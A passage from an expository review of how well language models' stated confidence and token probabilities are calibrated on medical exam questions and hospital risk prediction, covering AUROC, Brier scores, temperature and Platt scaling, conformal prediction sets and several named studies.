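GPT-3.5's results illustrate what these AUROCs mean in practice. The model answered about 60% of the questions correctly, or roughly 1,516 right and 1,006 wrong. Suppose a doctor accepts every answer above the best threshold and checks the rest.

The best threshold for stated confidence is 98, which separates answers rated 100 from all the others because the ratings are multiples of five. About 95% of the right answers pass, but so do 91% of the wrong ones. The doctor accepts about 2,355 answers, of which 61% are right, barely more than the 60% of all answers that are right. Checking the other 167 catches only about 91 of the 1,006 errors.

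The best threshold for token probability is also 98%, but only 37% of the wrong answers pass it. The doctor now checks about 1,150 answers and catches about 634 errors. GPT-3.5's token probability is therefore informative, but 27% of the answers accepted without checking are still wrong, which is too many to be safe.

For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives a much better result. Checking the 28% of answers with the lowest token probabilities would catch about 87% of the errors, and 98% of the remaining answers would be right. Its stated confidence also helps, since using it to choose 38% of the answers to check would catch about 74% of the errors. Bentegeac and colleagues conclude that stated confidence failed to predict accuracy, which is true of GPT-3.5 and Phi-3-Mini but too strong for GPT-4o.

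For four models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the best token threshold rounds to 100%, so the useful differences are in the decimals. An answer at 99.99% may be more likely to be correct than one at 99.6%, but both would display as 100% in whole percentages. Bentegeac and colleagues don't describe a separate set of questions for choosing the thresholds, and a threshold usually works slightly less well on new questions than on those used to choose it.

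### Informative but too high

Gemma-2-9B's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.74 but a Brier score of 0.35, where lower is better. The published shares imply that the model got about 60% of the questions right. Assigning every answer a probability of 60% would have given a Brier score of 0.24, and assigning 100% would have given 0.40. The token probabilities were therefore useful for ranking answers by how likely they were to be right, but a doctor who took them at face value would have been badly misled.

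Phi-3-Mini's stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.51. Its Brier score was 0.42, the same as if it had stated 98% for every answer. At the other extreme, GPT-4o's Brier score was 0.10 for stated confidence and 0.09 for token probability. Stating 89% for every answer would also have given GPT-4o a score of about 0.10, so most of its advantage in Brier score came from getting more questions right.

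The calibration errors follow the same pattern, at above 40 percentage points for Phi-3-Mini, above 30 for GPT-3.5 and below 10 for GPT-4o. Token probability had a lower Brier score than stated confidence in every model, and a lower calibration error in all but a few of the larger models.

Bentegeac and colleagues suggest that models learn to state high numbers from text in which people use numbers to exaggerate. They also suggest that models state multiples of five because they imitate how people express confidence. Neither idea would explain why the token probabilities were also too high.

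### Other prompts and other languages

Changing the prompt made little difference for most models. Bentegeac and colleagues told the models that they were medical experts, changed the confidence scale to 0 to 1, and put three worked examples before the question. The examples raised GPT-3.5's token AUROC from 0.70 to 0.74 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 0.73 to 0.76. Token probability also worked about equally well on basic science and clinical questions, but the figures for that comparison need some caution because several of the printed confidence intervals don't contain their own estimates.

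Token probability also distinguished correct from incorrect answers better than stated confidence did on exams from India, France, Taiwan and mainland China. But on the mainland Chinese questions, its AUROC was only 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Bentegeac and colleagues think that these small models were probably trained on too little Chinese text.

They also tested two alternatives to the probability of the chosen letter. One was the Shannon entropy of the answer letters,

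$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

which is 0 when one letter has all the probability and highest when the letters share it equally. Its AUROC was almost identical to that of the token probability, at 0.82 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for GPT-4o. The other alternative was perplexity, which combines the probabilities of all the tokens in the reply. It did worse in every model. For Llama-3.1-70B, its AUROC was 0.77, against 0.84 for the letter alone. A likely reason is that most of the reply was a fixed template, and the probability of producing "The correct answer is" has nothing to do with medicine.

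In *Do Large Language Models have Shared Weaknesses in Medical Question Answering?*, Bean, Korgul and colleagues (2023) report a similar result for 874 questions from Polish licensing exams. In every open model they tested, answers with a higher token probability were more likely to be right. They fitted a logistic curve to each model's results, and the slopes for the four main open models ranged from 1.03 to 1.92. On those curves, raising the token probability from 50% to 90% multiplies the odds of a right answer by between 1.5 and 2.2. In a calibrated model, the same increase would multiply the odds by nine, from 1 to 1 up to 9 to 1, so the token probabilities greatly exaggerated the differences between answers.

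### Stated confidence on other medical exams

Omar and colleagues tested stated confidence in twelve models on 1,965 questions from five medical specialties. The set consists of 655 original questions and two GPT-4 rewordings of each, so it is less varied than its size suggests. They asked the models to give a percentage for every option, which can lower the confidence stated for the chosen answer.

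Less accurate models tended to be more confident. GPT-3.5 averaged 82% confidence with 49% accuracy, and Gemini averaged 87% confidence with 59% accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were slightly underconfident, with Claude averaging 70% confidence and 74% accuracy.

However, none of the models was much less confident when it was wrong. Across the twelve models, confidence averaged 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. The largest difference in the paper's table was 5.9 percentage points, for Llama-3-70B, although the paper's text gives the largest as 5.4. Qwen2-7B was slightly more confident when it was wrong. GPT-4o averaged 64.4% for right answers and 59.0% for wrong ones, with standard deviations of about 15 points. If those deviations describe individual answers and the confidences are roughly bell-shaped, GPT-4o's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with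 an AUROC of about 0.60. Asking for every option had removed GPT-4o's overconfidence, but its confidence was still not much use for finding errors.

Studies with simpler rating scales report the same weakness. *Performance of the Large Language Models* found that on China's nurse licensing exam, GPT-4o gave 67 of its 71 wrong answers a confidence score of 8 or more. DeepSeek V3 did so for 33 of 35, and Gemini 2.0 Pro for 30 of 32. The difference between GPT-4o's scores for right and wrong answers was statistically significant. Four of the five answers it scored below 8 were wrong, but checking only those five would have missed 94% of its errors.

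### Newer models

More accurate models have less room for overconfidence, because a model that gets 90% of its answers right can't be more than 10 points too confident on average. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial models on 2,000 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical exam questions, with 100 questions from each of 20 specialties. Each model first explained and gave its answer. A second prompt then showed it that answer and asked for a score from 0 to 100. This prompt was awkwardly worded, since it called the score "uncertainty" even though 100 meant certain.

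| Model | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy, at 90.4%, but fifth in calibration, with an ECE of 0.094. That is close to the largest ECE possible for an overconfident model with this accuracy. If Gemini 2.5 was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 99.8%.

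Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead over GPT-5 is too small to mean much. Boie and colleagues calculated the ECE separately for each specialty and averaged the results. With only 100 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 90% can easily score 87% or 93% by chance, and the ECE counts deviations in either direction as error. Even a perfectly calibrated model would therefore have an ECE of at least about 0.02 by this method. The study reports no significance tests.

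The differences between specialties were larger. The average ECE was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were also least accurate. Boie and colleagues suggest that preventive medicine has more ambiguous answers, but they didn't control for how hard the questions were.

Boie and colleagues do not report AUROC for correctness, so the ranking of the six models does not show which of them best identifies its own mistakes.

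Good calibration on exam questions doesn't necessarily carry over to other medical tasks. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on 94 multiple-choice cases with ultrasound images. The ECE of Claude's stated confidence was 0.340, more than five times its ECE on the text questions, and Gemini's was 0.208. Measuring confidence by agreement over 20 replies reduced the ECE to 0.304 for Claude and 0.168 for Gemini, and another agreement-based measure reduced it to 0.266 and 0.119. These estimates are uncertain because there were so few cases, and the 95% confidence interval for the ECE of Claude's stated confidence runs from 0.244 to 0.439.

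Some newer models may be underconfident instead. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark* compared Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 on telling apart four autoimmune diseases that cause blisters in the mouth. Claude's ECE was 0.251 and Gemini's was 0.083, yet their Brier scores were almost the same, at 0.104 and 0.109. This suggests that Claude was underconfident. If it had been overconfident by 25 points, at least a quarter of its diagnoses would have been wrong, and that many confident errors would have raised its Brier score well above 0.104. Claude also gave fewer high-confidence ratings, 88 of 200 compared with 128 for Gemini.

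Underconfidence also appears outside medicine. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a private set of multiple-choice questions, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. It had the best Brier score of the models tested, 0.103, and its stated probabilities clearly separated right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, and its stated probabilities clustered near 25% or between 80% and 100%. Overconfidence is still common, but it is no longer safe to assume that a new model is overconfident.

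### Temperature scaling

If a model's probabilities are consistently too high, a simple correction can bring them down. Temperature scaling divides every option's score by the same number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

This is the same operation as the temperature setting in text generation, but here researchers choose $T$ to make the probabilities match the model's accuracy on questions with known answers.

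If a question has two options and one scores 6 higher than the other, the model gives the higher-scoring option a probability of 99.8%. Dividing both scores by $T = 4$ shrinks the difference to 1.5 and lowers the probability to 82%. On another question, where the difference is only 2, the probability falls from 88% to 62%. The same option leads in each case, so the model's answers and accuracy don't change. The model also remains more confident on the first question than on the second.

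Suppose that the leading option's logit is 6 higher than the next on all of 100 questions, and that 82 of the answers are right. Setting $T = 4$ reduces the ECE from 0.18 to practically zero. But it lowers the confidence of every answer equally, from 99.8% to 82%, so the correctness AUROC is still 0.5. The correction only matches confidence to the model's overall accuracy, which the researchers already knew from the answer key. It adds no medical knowledge and doesn't help identify which 18 answers are wrong.

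Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested this correction on two small open models, both compressed to 4-bit form. Qwen2.5-7B is a general model, and Jais-adapted-7B is a version of Llama 2 with further training in Arabic. They answered 2,816 English questions from MedMCQA and 4,927 Arabic questions from MedAraBench. Mariya chose $T$ on a random half of the questions, measured the ECE on the other half, and averaged the results of 20 such splits.

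| | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE before | $T$ | ECE after | Correctness AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56.1% | 94.8% | 0.386 | 8.7 | 0.068 | 0.734 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43.0% | 91.6% | 0.486 | 10.9 | 0.035 | 0.646 |
| Jais, English | 36.9% | 61.1% | 0.242 | 3.4 | 0.042 | 0.600 |
| Jais, Arabic | 30.8% | 61.8% | 0.309 | 5.7 | 0.042 | 0.579 |

Before correction, Qwen gave its answers a probability above 99% on 69% of the English questions, but only 66% of those answers were right. Adjusting the probabilities with a single number removed between 82% and 93% of the calibration error.

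Scaling leaves the AUROC unchanged because Mariya ranked the answers by the difference between the two highest scores. After scaling, 98% of Jais's Arabic answers fell into two groups with average confidences of 27% and 33%. These averages are close to its accuracy of 31%, so the ECE is low, but they hardly separate right answers from wrong ones.

After the correction, Qwen's confidence in its English answers still had a useful spread, from about 29% to 83%. The most confident group averaged 83% confidence but was 92% accurate, so the correction had made those answers underconfident. A single value of $T$ can't fix every level of confidence. The same value also doesn't suit every set of questions, since Qwen needed a higher one in Arabic than in English. Mariya doesn't attribute that difference to language, because the two sets also differ in subject, difficulty and number of options.

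Scaling can't fix a preference for a particular letter either. Jais chose option C for 60% of the Arabic questions, though C was correct for only 24%. It also sometimes answered with an Arabic letter instead of a Latin one, so Mariya added the two probabilities for each option. Counting only Latin letters changed the chosen answer on 35% of the questions, but accuracy only fell from 30.8% to 29.7%. When a model's accuracy is this low, its token probabilities partly reflect which script and option position it favors.

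The practical effect of better ranking is clearest when a model answers only the questions on which it is most confident. Qwen's error rate in English fell from 44% on all questions to 10% on the fifth it was most confident about, while Jais's error rate in Arabic fell only from 69% to 54%.

### Prediction sets

A model can also express uncertainty by giving several options, called a prediction set, instead of one. Conformal prediction builds these sets to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

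It starts with $m$ questions whose answers are known. For each question $i$, let $p_{i,y_i}$ be the probability that the model gave to the right option, and let

$$s_i = 1 - p_{i,y_i}$$

A high $s_i$ means the model gave the right option a low probability. For a target of 90%, researchers sort the $m$ values from lowest to highest and use the one at position $0.9(m+1)$, rounded up, as the threshold $q$. On a new question, the set includes every option $k$ for which $1 - p_k \le q$.

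With 99 known questions, $q$ is the 90th smallest value. If $q$ is 0.85, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 15%. Probabilities of 70%, 20%, 6% and 4% give a set of two options, while 30%, 28%, 22% and 20% give a set of all four. If the new questions come from the same source as the known ones, the sets will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time on average. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

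In Mariya's study, the method's coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 tests, but the sets were often too large to be useful. At the 90% target with scaled probabilities, they contained an average of 63% of the options for Qwen in English, 78% for Qwen in Arabic, 86% for Jais in English, and 89% for Jais in Arabic. Picking options at random would require 90% of them to reach the same target. For Jais in Arabic, two thirds of the sets contained every option.

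Temperature scaling barely changed the size of the sets. Qwen's English sets averaged 2.51 of the four options both before and after scaling. This is because $q$ adjusts to the probabilities the model produces. When a model often gives the right option little probability, $q$ has to be high enough to include that option, so the sets also include many wrong ones. Smaller sets require a model that better separates right options from wrong ones.

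The 90% also holds only on average. When Qwen's scaled English sets contained a single option, that option was right 87% of the time. Coverage by subject ranged from 81% in microbiology to 96%. A doctor who relied on the 90% for a particular subject could therefore take a larger risk than expected.

Larger models can produce much smaller sets. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) built sets from 20 sampled replies per question instead of token probabilities. The sets from three models with 70 billion parameters averaged between 1.1 and 1.4 options. DeepSeek-R1-70B's sets averaged 1.18 options and contained the right answer 93.8% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B's sets averaged 1.08 options but contained the right answer only 85.5% of the time, below the 90% target. These models were far more accurate than Qwen and Jais, which probably explains much of the difference in set size, but the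 studies also used different questions and methods.

### No method wins everywhere

Testoni and Calixto also compared several confidence measures in ten open models, using 1,810 questions from eleven clinical specialties. Semantic entropy, which measures disagreement among repeated replies, performed best overall. To calculate it, they asked each question ten times with the options in a different order, grouped the replies by the option chosen, and took the entropy of the shares. Measures that needed only one reply, including the average token probability, were mostly poor at both calibration and ranking.

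This finding seems to contradict the good results for token probability on US licensing questions because the two studies measured different things. Bentegeac and colleagues used the probability of a single answer letter. Testoni and Calixto asked for a longer answer and averaged over its tokens, many of which say little about which option is right. Token probability seems to work best when it comes from the one token that decides the answer. The weak results for perplexity in Bentegeac and colleagues' study also support this.

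Semantic entropy had exceptions too. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, answered only 51% of the obstetrics and gynaecology questions correctly, but its semantic entropy was the best at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its calibration was among the worst. Three OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1, had good calibration but were surprisingly poor at separating right answers from wrong ones.

For models that reason before answering, Testoni and Calixto used the reasoning itself to predict whether an answer was right. They counted its tokens, its self-directed questions and its uses of "Wait", then trained a simple regression on these counts using 40% of the questions. On common specialties, this method worked nearly as well as semantic entropy and needed one reply instead of ten. Longer reasoning went with more errors in both models they tested. On less common specialties, the method worked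 well for DeepSeek-R1-70B but helped much less for s1.1-32B.

The ranking of methods can also reverse between datasets. Ren and colleagues compared 27 methods on open-ended diagnosis, using three datasets of 171 to 231 cases each. Ten used token probabilities, thirteen used agreement between replies, and four asked the model to assess its own answer. Self-assessment was best at separating right diagnoses from wrong ones on DDXPlus, a set of synthetic patients, and on MediTOD, a set of doctor-patient dialogues. On cases from MedQA, which also supplied the US questions for Bentegeac and colleagues, agreement did best and self-assessment did poorly.

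A method that worked on one dataset could fail on another. With Llama-3.1, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.766 on the MedQA cases but 0.501, about chance, on DDXPlus. A hospital that chose it for its results on exam cases could find that it didn't work on another kind of patient record.

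## Estimating a hospital patient's risk of disease from records

Exam questions have settled answers, but a hospital record usually leaves some uncertainty about whether a patient has or will develop a disease. An experienced doctor might put the chance of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at 30% for two patients with matching records, even if only one turns out to have it. A good forecaster therefore gives many intermediate probabilities.

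In studies that checked models against real patients, the models' risk estimates were often far too high for uncommon outcomes. Models ranged from no better than chance to about as good as specialists at ranking patients by risk.

### From a probability to a treatment

The pre-test probability is the chance that a patient has a disease before the doctor knows the result of a particular test. The result then changes the odds, which are $p/(1-p)$ for a probability $p$:

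$$\text{post-test odds} = \text{pre-test odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

A test result's likelihood ratio is how many times more common that result is in people with the disease than in people without it. Suppose a positive result has a ratio of 6. A pre-test probability of 20% means odds of 0.25, and multiplying by 6 gives odds of 1.5, or a probability of 60%. If a model had wrongly put the pre-test probability at 90%, the same result would raise it to 98%.

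Whether to treat also depends on what each mistake costs. Let $B$ be the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and $H$ the net harm of treating one who doesn't. Treatment is worthwhile on average if $pB > (1-p)H$, which means that $p$ must exceed the treatment threshold

$$p^{*} = \frac{H}{H + B}$$

*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) traces this formula to a 1980 paper by Pauker and Kassirer. The threshold is 10% if the benefit is nine times the harm, and 90% if the harm is nine times the benefit. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it isn't very probable, with a suspicious lung lesion, for which they want near certainty before giving chemotherapy.

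Doctors also have a lower threshold, below which they neither test nor treat. For clinicians judging written influenza cases in *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza*, the test threshold was 23.7% and the treatment threshold was 62.8%. They would therefore neither test nor treat at an estimate of 10%, test at 40%, and treat without testing at 80%. A model whose probabilities are mostly near 0% or 100% would almost never recommend a test.

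These decisions need accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking of patients. But according to *CURA* (2026), the vast majority of studies that predict risk with clinical language models focus on ranking, with little attention to calibration.

### Two models that ranked patients no better than chance

*Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) tested instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B on the records of 660 patients at a large US medical centre. Physicians had reviewed the patients' charts and determined that 43% had sepsis, 16% had arrhythmia (an abnormal heart rhythm) and 11% had congestive heart failure.

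The researchers turned each record into text with a template that listed the patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results. The template also described every patient as "getting worse", which could have pushed the estimates up. To get the token probability, they asked whether the patient had the disease, with "A" for yes and "B" for no, and applied the softmax to the scores of the two options. To get the stated probability, they asked how likely the patient was to have the disease.

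Neither kind of probability was useful for ranking patients by risk. The mean outcome AUROC was 49.9% for token probabilities (95% confidence interval 47.8% to 51.9%) and 50.9% for stated probabilities (48.7% to 53.1%). A conventional XGBoost classifier, which combines many small decision trees, did better on all three diseases when trained on the same records.

Gao and colleagues also measured calibration. In risk prediction, the ECE compares the predicted risk with the share of patients who have the disease, rather than confidence with the share of right answers. The table shows their results without demographic details, and a row calculated for a model that gives every patient a risk of 33%.

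| ECE | Sepsis | Arrhythmia | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the records | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Mistral-7B, token probability | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Llama3-70B, token probability | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Constant 33% (calculated) | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Mistral-7B, stated probability | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Llama3-70B, stated probability | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B embeddings and classifier | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
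| Llama3-70B embeddings and classifier | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

### A constant answer can look well calibrated

Gao and colleagues report that the token probabilities always lay between 0.323 and 0.337, so they were not polarised. With two options, the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" therefore varied by only about 0.06 across patients. AUROC depends only on the order in which the probabilities rank patients, so even differences this small could have produced a high AUROC, but the average was 50%, which is no better than chance.

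If every patient gets about 33%, the ECE is the distance between 33% and the share of patients who have the disease. That gives 0.10 for sepsis, 0.17 for arrhythmia and 0.22 for heart failure, close to the reported errors. These errors therefore probably reflect how common each disease was, and are weak evidence of how well the models understood it. This is an inference from the published figures. Gao and colleagues say that performance deteriorated for less common diseases, but giving every patient the same probability would produce the same pattern in the calibration of token probabilities.

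The match isn't exact, because a constant of 36% or 37%, slightly outside the reported range, fits Llama's three errors better. It is also unclear why two different models would give every patient nearly the same number. A softmax over three almost equal scores gives each about a third, so the number might come from how the researchers' code read the scores, although the paper describes only two options.

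The same reasoning helps explain a strange result for Llama's stated probabilities. Their ECE for heart failure was 0.77 when the text left out demographic details, but 0.01 when it included the patient's sex. Adding race instead gave 0.04, and adding ethnicity gave 0.03. Knowing a patient's sex can't plausibly improve a diagnosis that much.

With 11% of patients affected, an ECE of 0.77 means that Llama's stated risks averaged about 88%, if they were too high throughout. An ECE of 0.01 means that they averaged between 10% and 12%. The most likely explanation is that the extra detail in the prompt made Llama switch from giving almost everyone a high number to giving almost everyone a low one, which happened to be close to the true rate. This is also an inference, because Gao and colleagues don't publish the individual estimates, but the overall AUROC for stated probabilities, which was still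 about 50%, supports it.

### Information that the probabilities leave out

Gao and colleagues got much better results when they trained an XGBoost classifier on the models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the text in a model's last layer, instead of using the models' answers. This classifier had the highest AUROC of the methods that used a language model, and for sepsis it nearly matched the classifier trained on the original records. Its ECE was at most 0.13 for all three diseases.

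Liu and colleagues found a similar result in four open models from the Qwen and Llama families, using descriptions of 768 women from a public diabetes dataset. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity could separate women who developed diabetes from those who didn't with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.83, about as well as conventional methods. The models' own decisions separated the two groups less well. With no penalties for errors specified, Llama-3.1-8B labelled 88% of the women who developed diabetes as high risk, but also 51% of those who didn't.

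These results show that a model can give poor probabilities even when the relevant information reaches its last layers. They don't prove that the models had worked out each patient's risk. The embeddings may just have preserved the patient measurements from the prompts, which the classifier then learned to use by training on real outcomes.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the models acted on treatment thresholds. They told the models that missing a case of diabetes was up to 20 times as bad as a false alarm, or the reverse. The formula above gives thresholds of about 5% and 95% for those extremes. They tried three wordings with each model, and describing one error as increasingly worse than the other consistently moved the decisions in the right direction in only 2 of the 12 combinations. A model might therefore make an unsuitable recommendation even when its risk estimate is accurate.

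### Good rankings with inflated risks

Newer models can rank patients much better than the two that Gao and colleagues tested, but their probabilities can still be far too high. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, tested a 9-billion-parameter model that returns token probabilities without writing any text. Its ECE was between 0.028 and 0.063 on three sets of exam questions and diagnostic cases. They then gave the model records from the first 24 hours of a hospital admission and asked whether the patient would die in hospital.

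MedJev's outcome AUROC was 0.926, compared with 0.902 for an XGBoost classifier trained on up to 1,000 local patients. But MedJev's good calibration on exam questions didn't carry over to patients. Its average predicted risk of death was 31.2%, while only 2.6% of the patients died. The ECE was 0.286, equal to the difference between these two rates.

The AUROC may be too high. Lee and colleagues had adapted the model using clinical notes from MIMIC-IV, the hospital database that also supplied the test patients, so it might have seen notes about some of them. Qwen3.5-9B, the general model they started from, still ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.899, but its ECE was even higher, at 0.426.

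Patients were harder to rank by their risk of other outcomes. For readmission within 30 days, MedJev's AUROC was 0.671 and its ECE was 0.272. The trained classifier's AUROC was only 0.684, which suggests that the records didn't contain much information about which patients would be readmitted.

Lee and colleagues corrected the probabilities with Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to patients whose outcomes are known:

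$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\log\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

Here $p$ is the original risk and $p'$ is the corrected one. Temperature scaling with two options is Platt scaling with $b$ set to zero. It leaves a risk of 50% unchanged, so it can't lower every patient's estimated risk, whereas Platt scaling can by adjusting $b$. For example, if $a$ is 1 and $b$ is −2.83, the correction divides the odds by 17, which lowers 31.2% to 2.6% and 90% to 35%.

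Fifty local patients were enough to reduce the ECE for death from 0.286 to about 0.03, and with more patients it fell to 0.007. A random sample of fifty would include only one or two deaths, so the correction probably reflected little more than the low death rate. As with temperature scaling, the AUROC didn't change.

In *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the first day's notes on intensive care patients with acute kidney failure and asked for a one-word answer on whether each patient would die in hospital. It answered "yes" for 93% of the patients who died and 87% of those who survived, so its answers did little to distinguish the two groups. They conclude that the model was overconfident, particularly when it was wrong.

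The sample had equal numbers of patients who died and patients who survived, whereas 19.3% of the original patients had died. At the original death rate, about 20% of the patients flagged by GPT-4o would die, so a "yes" would be almost uninformative. This may be partly because the model was instructed to answer "yes" if the note suggested that the patient was at risk of dying, which is true of many intensive care patients who survive.

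### Stated and token risks in intensive care

In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and Qwen3-14B predict whether 3,228 intensive care patients would die in hospital, based on a series of measurements. They compared the models' stated probabilities with their token probabilities.

When the models answered without reasoning, their token probabilities covered a wide range. The stated probabilities clustered on a few round numbers. For gpt-oss-120b, the seven most common stated values accounted for 75.3% of patients, while the seven most common token values accounted for only 10.5%. There were 55 different stated values and 1,375 different token values. Token probabilities therefore produce fewer ties, but they don't necessarily rank patients better. Jang and colleagues rely on Gu and colleagues' study of two-option questions for evidence that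 they do.

When the models reasoned before answering, this advantage disappeared, and the lowest token confidence that gpt-oss-120b gave to any patient was 0.9998. Jang and colleagues call this risk polarisation. The reasoning ended with an explicit verdict that the answer token could repeat, such as that the patient was likely to die, in 71.7% of cases for gpt-oss-120b and 44.1% for Qwen3-14B.

When a model reasons before answering, asking it to state a probability is more practical than sampling many chains of reasoning and counting how often they predict death. For gpt-oss-120b, sampling required about 30 chains to rank patients better than a single stated probability did. The choice between stated and token probabilities therefore depends on whether the model reasons first.

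With ten samples, gpt-oss-120b had an AUROC of 76.0% and an ECE of 0.236. Telling the model to weigh the evidence for survival and for death lowered the ECE to 0.205 and barely changed the AUROC. One-sided reasoning seems to account for part of the calibration error, but most of the error remained.

Jang and colleagues also measured the Brier scores of stated probabilities on five datasets. The outcome is sepsis within six hours in P19 and death in hospital in the others. The second column below, calculated from the share of patients with the outcome, is the score from giving every patient the average risk.

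| Dataset and share with the outcome | Average risk for everyone | GPT-5.1 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P12, 14.2% | 0.122 | 0.103 | 0.185 | 0.309 |
| P19, 4.0% | 0.039 | 0.084 | 0.187 | 0.527 |
| MIMIC-III, 13.2% | 0.115 | not tested | 0.174 | 0.484 |
| MIMIC-IV, 13.4% | 0.116 | not tested | 0.161 | 0.262 |
| eICU, 17.6% | 0.145 | not tested | 0.165 | 0.382 |

Only GPT-5.1 on P12 did better than quoting the average risk for every patient. Other models' estimates could still help distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. For example, gpt-oss-120b had an AUROC of 81.2% on P12 and 79.5% on eICU. Qwen3-4B's ECE on P19 was 0.679, which would mean an average stated sepsis risk of about 72% if its estimates were too high throughout, compared with a true rate of 4%.

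Jang and colleagues' solution, also called TRIAGE, trains Qwen3-4B-Base to write the evidence for each outcome separately and then answer without first stating a conclusion. This keeps the answer's token probability from just reflecting a conclusion the model has already written. After the first stage of training, the average ECE over the five datasets was still 0.180. A second stage, which used reinforcement learning and trained the answer's probability directly on the true outcomes, reduced the average to 0.038.

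The remaining error after the first stage may come mostly from the training data. Jang and colleagues included three examples for each patient who died and one for each survivor, which raises the death rate on P12 from 14.2% to about 33%. A model that learned the higher rate would overestimate risk by 0.19 on average, and the reported ECE was 0.190. On P19, they used six examples for each patient with sepsis. The same calculation gives an average overestimate of 0.16, and the reported ECE was 0.149. If this inference is right, removing verdicts prevents polarisation but does not correct the average predicted risk.

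### A model and two intensive care specialists

A model's risk estimates can also be reasonably accurate. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.5 Thinking with two specialists at a Turkish hospital in predicting delayed cerebral ischaemia. This loss of blood supply to the brain can follow bleeding from a burst aneurysm, typically between days 3 and 14. It affected 60 of the 201 patients in the main analysis.

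The model and the specialists estimated each patient's risk from data up to day 1, day 3 and day 5. The model's AUROC rose from 0.703 to 0.747 as data accumulated, while the specialists' ranged from 0.712 to 0.764. Some of the later data came from patients who already had the complication. When Ay and colleagues included only patients who had not developed it by day 5, the model's AUROC was 0.706 on day 1 and 0.710 on day 5, so the extra data hardly helped.

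The specialists chose one of four risk ranges, while the model gave a percentage, which produces fewer ties. When the model's estimates were sorted into the same four ranges, its AUROC on day 1 fell to 0.666, and the study could no longer show that its performance was close enough to theirs. An existing score for early brain swelling had an AUROC of 0.716 on its own.

To assess calibration, Ay and colleagues fitted a curve of the same form as Platt scaling. An intercept $b$ of 0 and a slope $a$ of 1 would mean that the risks needed no correction. The slopes were between 0.807 and 0.969, and none differed clearly from 1. The intercept was −0.037 on day 1 and −0.348 on day 5, when a stated risk of 40% corresponded to an actual risk of about 32%. This overestimate is small compared with those of the other models. The Brier scores were 0.183 to 0.189, slightly better than the 0.21 from giving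 everyone the average risk.

The model also rated patients as low risk less often than the specialists did. On day 5 it gave a low risk to only 3.3% of the patients who developed the complication, compared with 15.0% and 16.7% for the specialists. But across the three days it rated only 30.5% of the unaffected patients as low risk, compared with about 53% for the specialists. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with unnecessary monitoring.

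Ay and colleagues also asked for a separate confidence score, which was much less useful than the risk estimate because it barely differed between correct and incorrect predictions. It averaged 74.0 to 74.6 for correct predictions and 73.0 to 73.1 for incorrect ones. About a quarter of the predictions with a confidence of 75 or more were wrong, but that error rate alone doesn't prove overconfidence.

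It is also unclear what confidence in a risk estimate should mean. If a model estimates a patient's risk of a complication at 30% and the complication occurs, the estimate may still have been correct. High confidence could mean that the risk is close to 30%, or that the patient will probably not have the complication. A doctor needs to know which meaning the model was asked to use.

### Giving a model the odds of each diagnosis

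If models don't know how common a disease is, including that information in the prompt might help. But Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues found in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* that the text models generate often doesn't reflect this information.

In one example, they gave Llama-3.3-70B made-up statistics about hospital workers. Of those on surgical wards, 8% had burnout and 13% had anxiety. Elsewhere, the figures were 16% and 10%. Surgical wards employed 18% of the workers. For a worker whose ward is unknown, the probabilities are

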